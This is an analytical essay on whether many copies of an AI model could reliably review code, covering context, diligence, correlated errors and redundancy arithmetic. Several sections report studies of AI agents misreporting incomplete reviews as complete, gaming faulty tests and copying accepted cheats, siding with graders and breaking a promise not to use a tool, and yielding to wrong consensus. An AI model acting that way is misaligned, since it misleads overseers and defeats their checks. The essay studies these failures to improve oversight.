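Reviewers can spot many problems with little context. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 confirmed issues from 200 pull requests, and engineers marked how much a reviewer would have to see to raise each one. The changed lines were enough for 754 issues. Another 518 required the rest of the file, and 233, about 15%, required other parts of the project.

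Zhang and colleagues then gave five models three extra snippets of code from the project, picked by a program for their similarity to the change. They report that when the program matched words, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, fell by 31%. The reported drop seems to be a labelling error. Their breakdown by type of issue implies that Claude's detection rate with those snippets was 43.6%, but their overall results list it as 35.75%, the figure the breakdown gives for DeepSeek-V3.2. The other models' results for this method are on the wrong rows too. With the rows corrected, the word-matched snippets changed no model's detection rate by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Even on the 233 issues that required the wider project, neither this method nor a more sophisticated search raised any model's detection rate by more than about two points.

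In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) found that models reviewed code worse when given more context. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests, first with little more than the changed lines and a summary, then with related code, and then with outlines of the tests as well. All eight scored lower with the fullest version than with the shortest. On problems that depended on surrounding code, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when it received such code. Kumar argues that the extra material draws the models' attention away from the change. But the fullest version was only about 2,500 tokens long, a few pages of code, and several of the models were already old, so the result is weak evidence about recent agents that can search a whole project for what they need.

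Other studies found modest benefits from added context. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding both neighbouring code and similar past changes raised the main score by 3.76 points when the model listed every issue it saw, and by 1.16 points when it reported only the main one. *LAURA* (2025) gave models surrounding code, written guidance and examples of past reviews. All three improved the comments, but removing the past reviews did the least harm. This is slight evidence against the hope that a model can learn reviewers' judgement from their old comments, though the model saw only a handful of examples. In *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.24 with a single file chosen by automatic search and 52.37 with ideal context, so finding the right file was not the main difficulty for at least that model.

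Companies also write standing instructions for their coding agents, often in a file called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested such files on programming tasks, not on reviews. The files did not generally raise the success rate, and they increased running costs by more than 20% on average. Project overviews didn't help, but the agents followed specific instructions, and Gloaguen considers the files useful for explaining unusual practices. A warning about the old loader is closer to a specific instruction than to an overview.

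Most of the context in these tests was code that any reviewer could have looked up. A fairer test of the loader example would take bugs that a company had already fixed, reintroduce them in new pull requests, and compare copies with the company's incident records to copies without them.

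## Whether copies would do the dull work of checking

Comparing a sample of images with their labels, as in the loader example, is dull, and people often skip it. Premise 3 is that copies would do it. Copies lack several of the motives that lead people to check too little, but some habits from their training have much the same effect.

### Why able people check too little

Skipping a check can be the right decision. For example, if a check takes an hour and has a 5% chance of saving the team 40 hours, it saves two hours on average. If a top researcher's hour is worth three of anyone else's, the company does better when that researcher works on something new. Someone whose time is worth less should do the check, but they may not know what to look for.

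Career incentives also discourage checking. A researcher who spends a week repeating a colleague's experiment and gets the same result has little to show for it, since promotions usually go to people with new results. If the result turns out to be wrong, the researcher has to tell the colleague, who may soon be reviewing the researcher's own code.

Reading code is also tiring. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed a change to five files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and some developers, chosen at random, saw these two files in reverse order. One bug was a condition that overlooked a group of customers. Developers had 64% lower odds of finding it when its file came last, which would turn a 50% chance into about 26%. Position made no difference to whether they found the other bug, a missing "break" statement.

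Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for a similar pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files cut those odds by 60%. The effect on bugs was much smaller, with later bug fixes involving 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. A later fix is only a rough sign that a reviewer missed something.

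When several people could do a check, each may leave it to the others. Code authors at Meta sometimes send a change to a whole team instead of a named reviewer. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 12,500 code authors in which the system picked one suitable person to review each such change. Time in review fell by 11.6%, but the experiment did not measure how many bugs reviewers found.

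In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only a team score found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. For example, if one person working alone would find 90% of failures, two people whose misses are unrelated should together find 99%. If each finds a quarter fewer, or 67.5%, together they find only 89%, about the same as one person alone. In the experiment, the drop in detection disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance.

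### The argument that copies have no such motives

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on automated firms, Patel expects them to have no principal-agent problem. This is the economists' term for a worker (the agent) who pursues aims other than the employer's (the principal's). The essay gives the idea only a sentence, but as an argument about checking it needs four assumptions:

1. People check too little because their interests differ from the company's.
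2. A copy has no aims except the company's.
3. Copies of one model behave alike, so if one is diligent, they all are.
4. A worker with the company's aims and enough judgement does all the checking that is worth doing.

The first assumption is about half right. Career worries and the wish to stay on good terms with colleagues are conflicts of interest, and a copy has no career to protect. Tiredness and the value of a top researcher's time are not conflicts of interest, but copies have an advantage there too, because their time costs much less and a company can start a fresh copy for every pull request, so none is tired from earlier work.

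Tests count against the fourth assumption, because agents often stop early for no apparent reason. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. They planted one to four defects in each set, and every set fit in the model's context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. The most thorough model, Claude Fable 5, read every file in only 47 of 100 runs.

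In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention that it hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

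In a footnote, Patel allows one exception to the claim about automated firms, which is that the principal-agent problem gets worse between the AI workers, who know everything, and the shareholders, who know "roughly nothing". The people in charge of an AI laboratory would be in a similar position. They would learn how thoroughly the copies had checked from the copies' own reports, and Smyth and colleagues found such reports unreliable.

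Agents may also check less as they work through a series of tasks. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) followed 106 agents, built on nine models, through 20 data-analysis tasks each. It recorded whether an agent looked at the data before deciding how to analyse it, for example to see whether the units made sense. Agents did so in 83% of the first ten tasks and 68% of the last ten. Yet wrong or missing answers fell slightly, from 31% to 29%. The agents may have dropped checks they didn't need. Or, if they all did the tasks in the same order, the later tasks may have needed less checking.

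### Rewards in place of motives

A model's closest equivalent to a motive is a disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, and much of this comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A copy has no reason to rush so that it can go home, but if hasty reviews scored as well as thorough ones, training would not have encouraged it to be thorough.

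OpenAI's AI code reviewer, which reads every pull request in the company's internal repositories, illustrates how hard it is to reward the right thing. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz of OpenAI explains that a comment is worth making when the harm it prevents outweighs the effort of verifying it plus the harm it would do if it were wrong. Nobody can observe these amounts directly. OpenAI can observe how many comments get a positive reaction (about 80%) and how many lead the author to change the code. Trębacz sees such reactions as a possible signal for further training.

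However, reactions can be wrong. Trębacz has several times dismissed a comment, then spent an hour on the code and found that the reviewer was right. A user with less time would have rejected the comment without checking the code.

Suppose training gives a reviewer +1 for each comment that users accept and −1 for each one they reject. If users accept nine in ten remarks about confusing variable names, such a remark scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If they accept only four in ten correct warnings about silent bugs, because these are harder to verify, a warning scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Training would then favour the trivial remarks and suppress the warnings, even though the warnings are worth far more. The reviewer would also get no penalty for missing a bug, because users would have no comment to reject. If training instead rewarded any review with at least one accepted comment, the reviewer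 would gain nothing by reading on after its first plausible finding.

A little evidence suggests that AI reviews draw attention to small faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but no more serious ones. The result could also mean that the AI was unable to find the serious ones.

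In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model side with its grader. This is hard to test because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so the researchers generated thousands of documents in which the two disagreed. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. Another set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one version of a model on each set and compared the code the two versions wrote. If each version tended to use the marks that the grader preferred in its own set of documents, the model was siding with the grader.

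They applied this method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. On average across three such style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader at later stages. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

The same trend appeared when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish the work only by using it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and leadership that wanted honesty, a late stage of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time. When the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the work finished, it did so 9% of the time. An early stage broke the promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the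 second.

The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed in the others, and o3 is an old model. But if the trend holds for reviewers, a copy's diligence will depend on what it believes its grader rewards, contrary to the second assumption. When the late stage believed that the grader rewarded honesty, however, it kept its promise more often than the early stage did under either belief. A laboratory that could recognise and reward thorough reviews might therefore get them more reliably from copies than from people.

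### What copies pick up from each other

Copies with the same weights can behave very differently depending on what they have just read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with preregistered methods and predictions, on 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish.

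Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code counted as accepted once it passed the visible tests.

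Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the label as permission, and the cheat also shows them a way to pass the test. The second would explain why, in an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw the rejected code still cheated.

These agents were writing code, but reviewers that share a log might pick up bad habits in a similar way. If the log shows that the team accepted a one-line approval of a 60-file change, later copies may take this as the standard. The effect depends on the model. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

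The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment gives some support to premise 3. It ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the AI authors, and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a model that often cheated as an author was still a strict reviewer, at least when the code was short and the rule was clear.

Knowing that others are checking could also make a copy less careful, as it does with people. Shehata and Li (2026) describe their results this way in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, but they actually tested whether a model gives in when simulated colleagues agree on a wrong answer. With two such colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on software problems fell from 100% to 23%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not give in at all. The models that gave in had often worked out the right answer first, so they were not saving effort. A laboratory can keep copies from giving in to each other by having them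 review separately and compare their verdicts afterwards.

### Leniency towards their own work

In a company of copies, the same model would often write and review a pull request, and it might judge its own work too leniently, as Epoch AI's test suggested.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied how ten models judge their own work. In one test, a model wrote a patch, a small change meant to fix a bug, and rated how likely it was to be correct. When the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, a working patch scored higher than a failing one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The ratings of failing patches rose the most.

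Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch itself made little difference. The leniency seems to come from continuing the same conversation rather than from favouring work by the same model, so a second copy that starts in a fresh conversation should mostly avoid it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) likewise found that reviews in a fresh session did better than repeated reviews in the original one. But *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) reports that a reanalysis left it unclear whether a fresh session beats a single review in the original session.

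Models also differ widely in how they judge their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which models modernised old code and then judged whether the new version still behaved the same way. The models made 262 errors that changed the code's behaviour, and they approved 83 of them (31.7%). Five models approved almost none of their own errors, while five others approved between 20% and 100%. The model with the highest error rate caught all of its errors. Some of the approvals probably reflect ignorance. Of the 83 approved errors, 75 concerned how the code handled numbers, and a model that misunderstands this would miss the same error in anyone's code.

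Some models even underrate their own work. In *UDA* (2025), models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. Self-review may also add little when a model has drafted carefully. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, which had spent more than twice as long on each draft and had probably already caught most of its errors.

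### How to measure diligence

A diligent copy would read every file that matters to a change and keep looking after it found the first bug. It would judge code written by its own model as strictly as anyone else's and admit what it had left unchecked. Planting known bugs is a better test of this diligence than checking the transcript for which files a copy opened, because a copy can open a file and pay little attention to its contents.

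For example, a laboratory could take 400 old pull requests, plant a bug in half of them and have a copy review them all in one long session. It would repeat this with the pull requests in a different order, so that each bug came early in some sessions and late in others. The untouched pull requests would show whether the copy was raising more false alarms as well. Suppose, as an illustration, that in one session the copy finds 60% of the 100 bugs in the first half of the queue and 45% of the 100 in the second half. The standard error of the difference is

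√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The drop of 15 points is about twice that, so a much smaller test could easily miss it.

This kind of test is easier to run with copies than with people. The laboratory can give the second half of the queue to fresh copies, and if they find 60% of the bugs, the length of the session is the problem. It could then start a new copy for every pull request, though each would know less about the project.

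The laboratory could also tell some copies that ten others will review the same change, or show them a log of hasty reviews that the team accepted, and see whether those copies find fewer bugs. If it then trains copies by rewarding them for finding planted bugs, it should reserve some kinds of bug for testing. Otherwise a high score might mean only that the copies have learned to look for the kinds of bug used in training.

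## Whether copies miss the same bugs

Even a copy that reads every file will overlook some bugs. The obvious remedy is to have more copies read the same files, and a simple sum makes this look very effective. If one review finds half the bugs, and every further review finds half of what is left, ten reviews miss only

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1% of the bugs. A thousand reviews, as in Aschenbrenner's example, would miss practically nothing.

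The calculation assumes that reviews are independent, so that a bug nine reviewers have missed is as easy for the tenth to find as any other bug. Reviews by copies are unlikely to be independent. If one copy accepts a training loss that flattens at 0.5 because nobody told it about the old data loader, another copy with the same weights and notes will probably accept it too. Researchers call such shared mistakes correlated errors.

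### Why the tenth copy adds little

The standard model of this problem comes from work on critical software such as flight control. Engineers hoped to make such software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and using the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the versions would tend to fail together even if the teams never communicated, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

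The same reasoning applies to finding bugs. Give each bug its own chance θ (theta) of escaping one review. Copies with the same weights and context have the same θ for a given bug, and only random variation decides which of them catch it. All n copies miss the bug with probability θ^n, so the share of bugs that n copies miss is the average of θ^n over all the bugs. This is never below the average of θ raised to the power n, which is the figure that independence would give. For two or more copies, the figures are equal only if every bug is equally hard to find. With two copies, the gap between them is the variance of θ, which measures how much the bugs differ in difficulty:

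average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each bug in one half of the bugs and a 90% chance of missing each bug in the other half. On average, one review misses (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 50% of the bugs, and two copies both miss (0.1² + 0.9²) / 2 = 41%.

| Number of reviews | Bugs missed if reviews were independent | Bugs missed by copies |
|---|---|---|
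| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

Ten copies do about as well as two and a half independent reviewers. The first two copies find nearly all the easy bugs, and each extra copy has a one-in-ten chance of finding each hard one.

A laboratory also can't predict from two reviews how many bugs ten would miss. Suppose instead that copies always miss 32% of the bugs, always find another 32%, and each have an even chance of finding any of the remaining 36%. One review again misses 50% and two miss 41%, as before, but ten miss 32%. To tell the two cases apart, the laboratory would have to plant bugs and have many copies review the code containing each bug. This is easier with copies than with people, since a person cannot review the same code ten times without remembering it.

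### Reviewers with different blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of bug that a given reviewer, and every copy of it, is likely to miss. Suppose the laboratory finds a second reviewer whose blind spots are the opposite of the first one's. Alone, it also misses half the bugs. If both review the code, one has a 0.9 chance of missing any given bug and the other has a 0.1 chance. Both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the pair misses 9% of the bugs. It would take 17 copies of either reviewer to do as well.

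The pair even misses fewer bugs than two independent reviewers, who would miss 25%. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) had shown that this is possible in theory for programs that teams write by different methods. For two different reviewers, the covariance of their θs replaces the variance in the formula above. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, if the bugs that are hard for one reviewer are easy for the other.

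The laboratory has to deliberately pair reviewers of different types to get down to 9%. If it drew two reviewers at random from a large staff with equal numbers of each type, half the pairs would be of the same type and miss 41% of bugs, and the other half would miss 9%. The average is 25%, the same as if the reviewers' misses were independent. Random pairs from a varied staff can therefore do about as well as independent reviewers, while pairs of copies still miss 41%.

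*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied this reasoning to an experiment on railway signalling software. Twenty-seven computer science students read the code to find faults, and 36 others tested it. Each of two programs contained eight planted faults. In the second program, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

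From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readers would miss 25.3% of the second program's faults, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. If readers and testers missed faults independently, the mixed pair would miss 21.7%. In the first program, the mixed pair would miss 19.9%, slightly more than the 19.4% expected under independence but less than the 23.5% for two readers. Testers did worse than readers on average in both programs, yet adding a tester to a reader helped more than adding a second reader. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact figures mean little, and nobody observed actual pairs at work.

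The experiment suggests that a company could get some variety from a single model by giving its copies different jobs. In the leaked website example, a new filter let in pages that also appeared in the test data. A copy that reads the filter's code may find nothing wrong, because the code does what its author intended. A copy that compares the test documents with the training text has a good chance of finding the overlap, even though it has the same weights.

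### Experiments with separately written programs

Eckhardt and Lee had to make up their difficulty figures, because hardly any data existed. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote an anti-missile program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases.

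Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such cases. On each of two cases, eight programs failed.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to an unclear specification. They also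 warned that the result came from one small program and showed only that redundancy might help less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems, using 23 models between them, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Twenty-one programs failed at least once. Among pairs of these programs, 87 of the 158 from different agent systems failed on exactly the same cases, as did 34 of the 52 from the same system. Most of the failures occurred because many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains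 them.

Ron and colleagues still recommend redundancy, because majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program produced more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest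 permitted size, where a laboratory would most want a second opinion.

These experiments concern writing code rather than reviewing someone else's, but the same gap in knowledge can cause errors in both. A model that confuses the two circles when it writes a program may well miss the same mistake when it reviews one.

### How similar language models' errors are

Large comparisons suggest that different companies' models make quite similar mistakes, so a laboratory may not be able to avoid most of the problem by mixing them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often. So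 did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Faulty questions may explain some of this agreement. If the official answer is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong together. The 60% also doesn't measure how often two models err on the same question. That rate matters more in code review, where any two reviewers who miss the same bug have made the same error.

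In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, adjusting for accuracy. The adjustment is needed because two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Even with it, they found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They also had nine models judge the answers of others. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. A laboratory that has a rival company's model review its code might therefore get a more lenient reviewer than it expects.

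Both of these studies used models that are now old. A later one, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of nine models from seven developers was worth. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

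k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

On the same scale, ten people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison probably favours people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many of the sentences were ambiguous. The models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people rejected. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar contrast in research where the errors of AI-written tests clustered tightly while people's were widely spread. Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ in code review.

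Repeated answers from a single model can be worth even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones, and thirty from different models about 1.65. On each question, a model's estimates varied independently around a typical answer that was itself wrong. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes the same pattern, in which copies differ by chance on each item but tend to fail on the same items because some are harder than others.

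### What makes two AI reviews differ

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reviewing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. In the main comparison, a first Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Claude review found 8 more. When GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, it found 29 more, for a total of 85 (57%).

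Some of that gain came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since it found 64 errors by itself. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining gap of four percentage points could be chance. The mixed pair also fell short of independence. Two independent reviews that found 56 and 64 errors would together find about

56 + 64 − (56 × 64) / 150 ≈ 96.

Song also measured how much the findings of any two reviews overlapped. Two reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62% of their combined findings, and reviews by different models shared 37 to 46%. Starting a fresh conversation made little difference to which errors Claude found. The study is small, a program matched the findings to the planted errors, and Song had no original output to check the records of the Claude reviews against. Still, the result roughly fits the larger studies of other tasks, in which a different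 model helps but shares many of the same misses.

Rewording the prompt seems to do very little. The value of Kohli's panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 votes when the wording, the order of the options or the amount of randomness changed, and it fell to 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step. Nogueira and colleagues gave every model three kinds of prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for unconventional solutions, and found that the choice of prompt had almost no effect on how much the programs' failures overlapped. A company that tells one copy to be "a sceptical statistician" and another to be "a careful engineer" should not assume it has two different reviewers.

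New information in the context could do more, because reviewers can't detect some bugs without it. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) identified four kinds of security flaw that all three tested models consistently missed. One was the exposure of internal data. To recognise it, a reviewer has to know which data are for internal use only, and the code alone does not show this. For such a flaw, θ is close to 1 for every copy of every model, so adding reviewers barely helps. A list of the internal data fields might lower θ for every copy.

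Copies that all start from the same notes can also miss the same bugs, because a mistake in the notes can mislead all of them. The laboratory could therefore give the notes to only some of the copies.

### When another copy of the same model helps

Repeated reviews by one model help most with bugs that it finds about half the time. If θ were 0.5 for every bug, the sum at the start of this section would be correct. Chance plays a large part in current reviews. The three Claude reviews in Song's study, all given the same material, found 56, 37 and 29 errors. But the two weaker reviews together found only 45 errors, fewer than the best one found alone.

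Chance can also affect which files an agent opens. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents left files unread in most of their reviews. If each copy skips different files, a second copy will read many of the files the first one missed, but if they all stop before the same last few files, it will read none of them. A laboratory could show each copy the files in a different order, so that the copies at least skip different ones.

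The value of extra copies also depends on how the laboratory combines their reports. The figures in the table are for a laboratory that acts on any bug at least one copy reports, so ten copies have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding each hard bug. If the laboratory acted only on bugs that most of the ten reported, it would almost never catch a hard one, because the copies that missed it would outvote any that saw it. Eckhardt and Lee found the same danger in redundant programs. In one of their examples, the system was most reliable with seven versions and became less reliable as more were added, because most versions were wrong on some inputs.

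*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

A bug report is often easier to check than a legal opinion. Someone who receives 15 legal opinions may have no way to tell which one is right, but a person or another copy can check a reported bug by reading the line in question or running a test that would fail if the bug were real. One correct report can therefore be enough. The laboratory also has to check the false alarms, though, which limits how many reviews are worth running.

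### The argument about Ava

In an online discussion of automated research, two people argued about Ava, an imaginary machine-learning researcher at a top laboratory that can duplicate its staff. One said that n copies of Ava would supply about n times as much research effort. The copies would all start with the same ideas and training, but engineers can retrain and think of new ideas. If the laboratory hired people instead, each new recruit would likely be further below Ava's level, because talent is limited.

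The critic accepted that a couple of copies would increase output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns after that. The critic said a large company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" that entrenched Ava's biases and blind spots throughout, and argued that science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, and rarely through a single genius.

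Ava's defender had in mind copies that work on many separate tasks, while the critic's objection applies mainly when copies check the same work. Suppose 1,000 pull requests contain one bug each, half of them easy for Ava and half hard, and that, as before, she misses 10% of the easy bugs and 90% of the hard ones. Ava has time to review 100 pull requests and finds about 50 bugs. Ten Avas who divide up all 1,000 find about 500. Ten Avas who all review the same 100 find about 83.

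A laboratory that leaves most of its code and experiments unchecked is in the position that Ava's defender describes. It can use a great many copies before any has to repeat another's work. Once everything has had one careful review, the critic's objection becomes much stronger.

Blind spots cause some trouble even when the copies divide the work. Of the 500 bugs that the ten Avas miss, about 450 are of the hard kind. A mixed staff, half with Ava's blind spots and half with the opposite ones, would also miss 500, but about 250 of each kind. The mixed staff would regularly find both kinds and could warn each other about them. If Ava's miss rate for the hard kind were close to 100%, a company of Avas might never learn that such bugs existed.

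A worse reviewer than Ava can be more useful than another Ava for a second review of the same code. Suppose a recruit finds 40% of the bugs that are hard for Ava and none of the easy ones, or 20% of all the bugs. Ava and the recruit together miss (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6) / 2 = 32% of the bugs, compared with 41% for two Avas. If the recruit instead finds 40% of the easy bugs and none of the hard ones, the pair misses 48%, hardly better than Ava alone.

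## What AI review has caught in code

Software companies had to decide how several people should check the same code long before AI could help. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. Members of a small team prepared alone, then went through the code together in a meeting led by a trained moderator. The code could not pass until its author had fixed the recorded faults. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%.

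Votta later found that reviewers discovered most faults while preparing alone for the inspection meeting, and Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without a meeting. On most teams, reviewers now leave written comments on pull requests when they have time. If people lose little by working separately, AI copies would probably lose little too.

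People now have less time for each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, and somewhat fewer of those that did. But by June 2026 their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate on pull requests with no trace of AI, and to 36% on those with one. Some of this drop may reflect larger changes with more routine code. Still, the usual alternative to an AI review is a quick look by a busy colleague, which is much easier to improve on than one of Fagan's inspections.

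### How a parallel review works

Suppose a pull request changes a function so that it returns the length of a run in milliseconds instead of seconds. Another file, which the pull request leaves alone, still reads the number as seconds when it decides whether to stop a run. A team of AI agents might find the problem in four steps:

1. Search: several agents read the change at the same time and follow its effects into the surrounding code. One of them looks up every place that uses the function and finds the other file.
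2. Verification: other agents try to confirm or refute each reported problem, for example by running the stopping rule on a run of normal length.
3. Merging: two agents may have described the same fault in different words, so the system combines their reports.
4. Ranking: the system puts the most serious problems first and posts them on the pull request.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that reviews code with AI agents, which the company released in March 2026 after months of internal use. Large or complex changes get more agents and a closer reading, and an average review takes about 20 minutes. A person still decides whether to approve each pull request.

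The search step works better when agents can look things up for themselves. Trębacz reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI let it explore the whole repository and run code. In the tests of project context described earlier, models gained little from extra code that a program had chosen for them. An agent checking the stopping rule can open the file that contains it and ignore the rest. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's older reviewer often lost track of early findings because it wrote them up only at the end. The newer one records problems as it reads and plans how to work through long pull requests. Positive feedback rose by 8.1% after GitHub switched to the new design.

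Verification improves precision but discards some real problems. Suppose the searching agents report 20 problems, of which 8 are real. If the verifying agents keep 90% of the real problems and 25% of the false ones, the author receives an average of 7.2 real problems and 3 false ones. Precision rises from 40% to about 71%, and the review loses fewer than one real problem on average.

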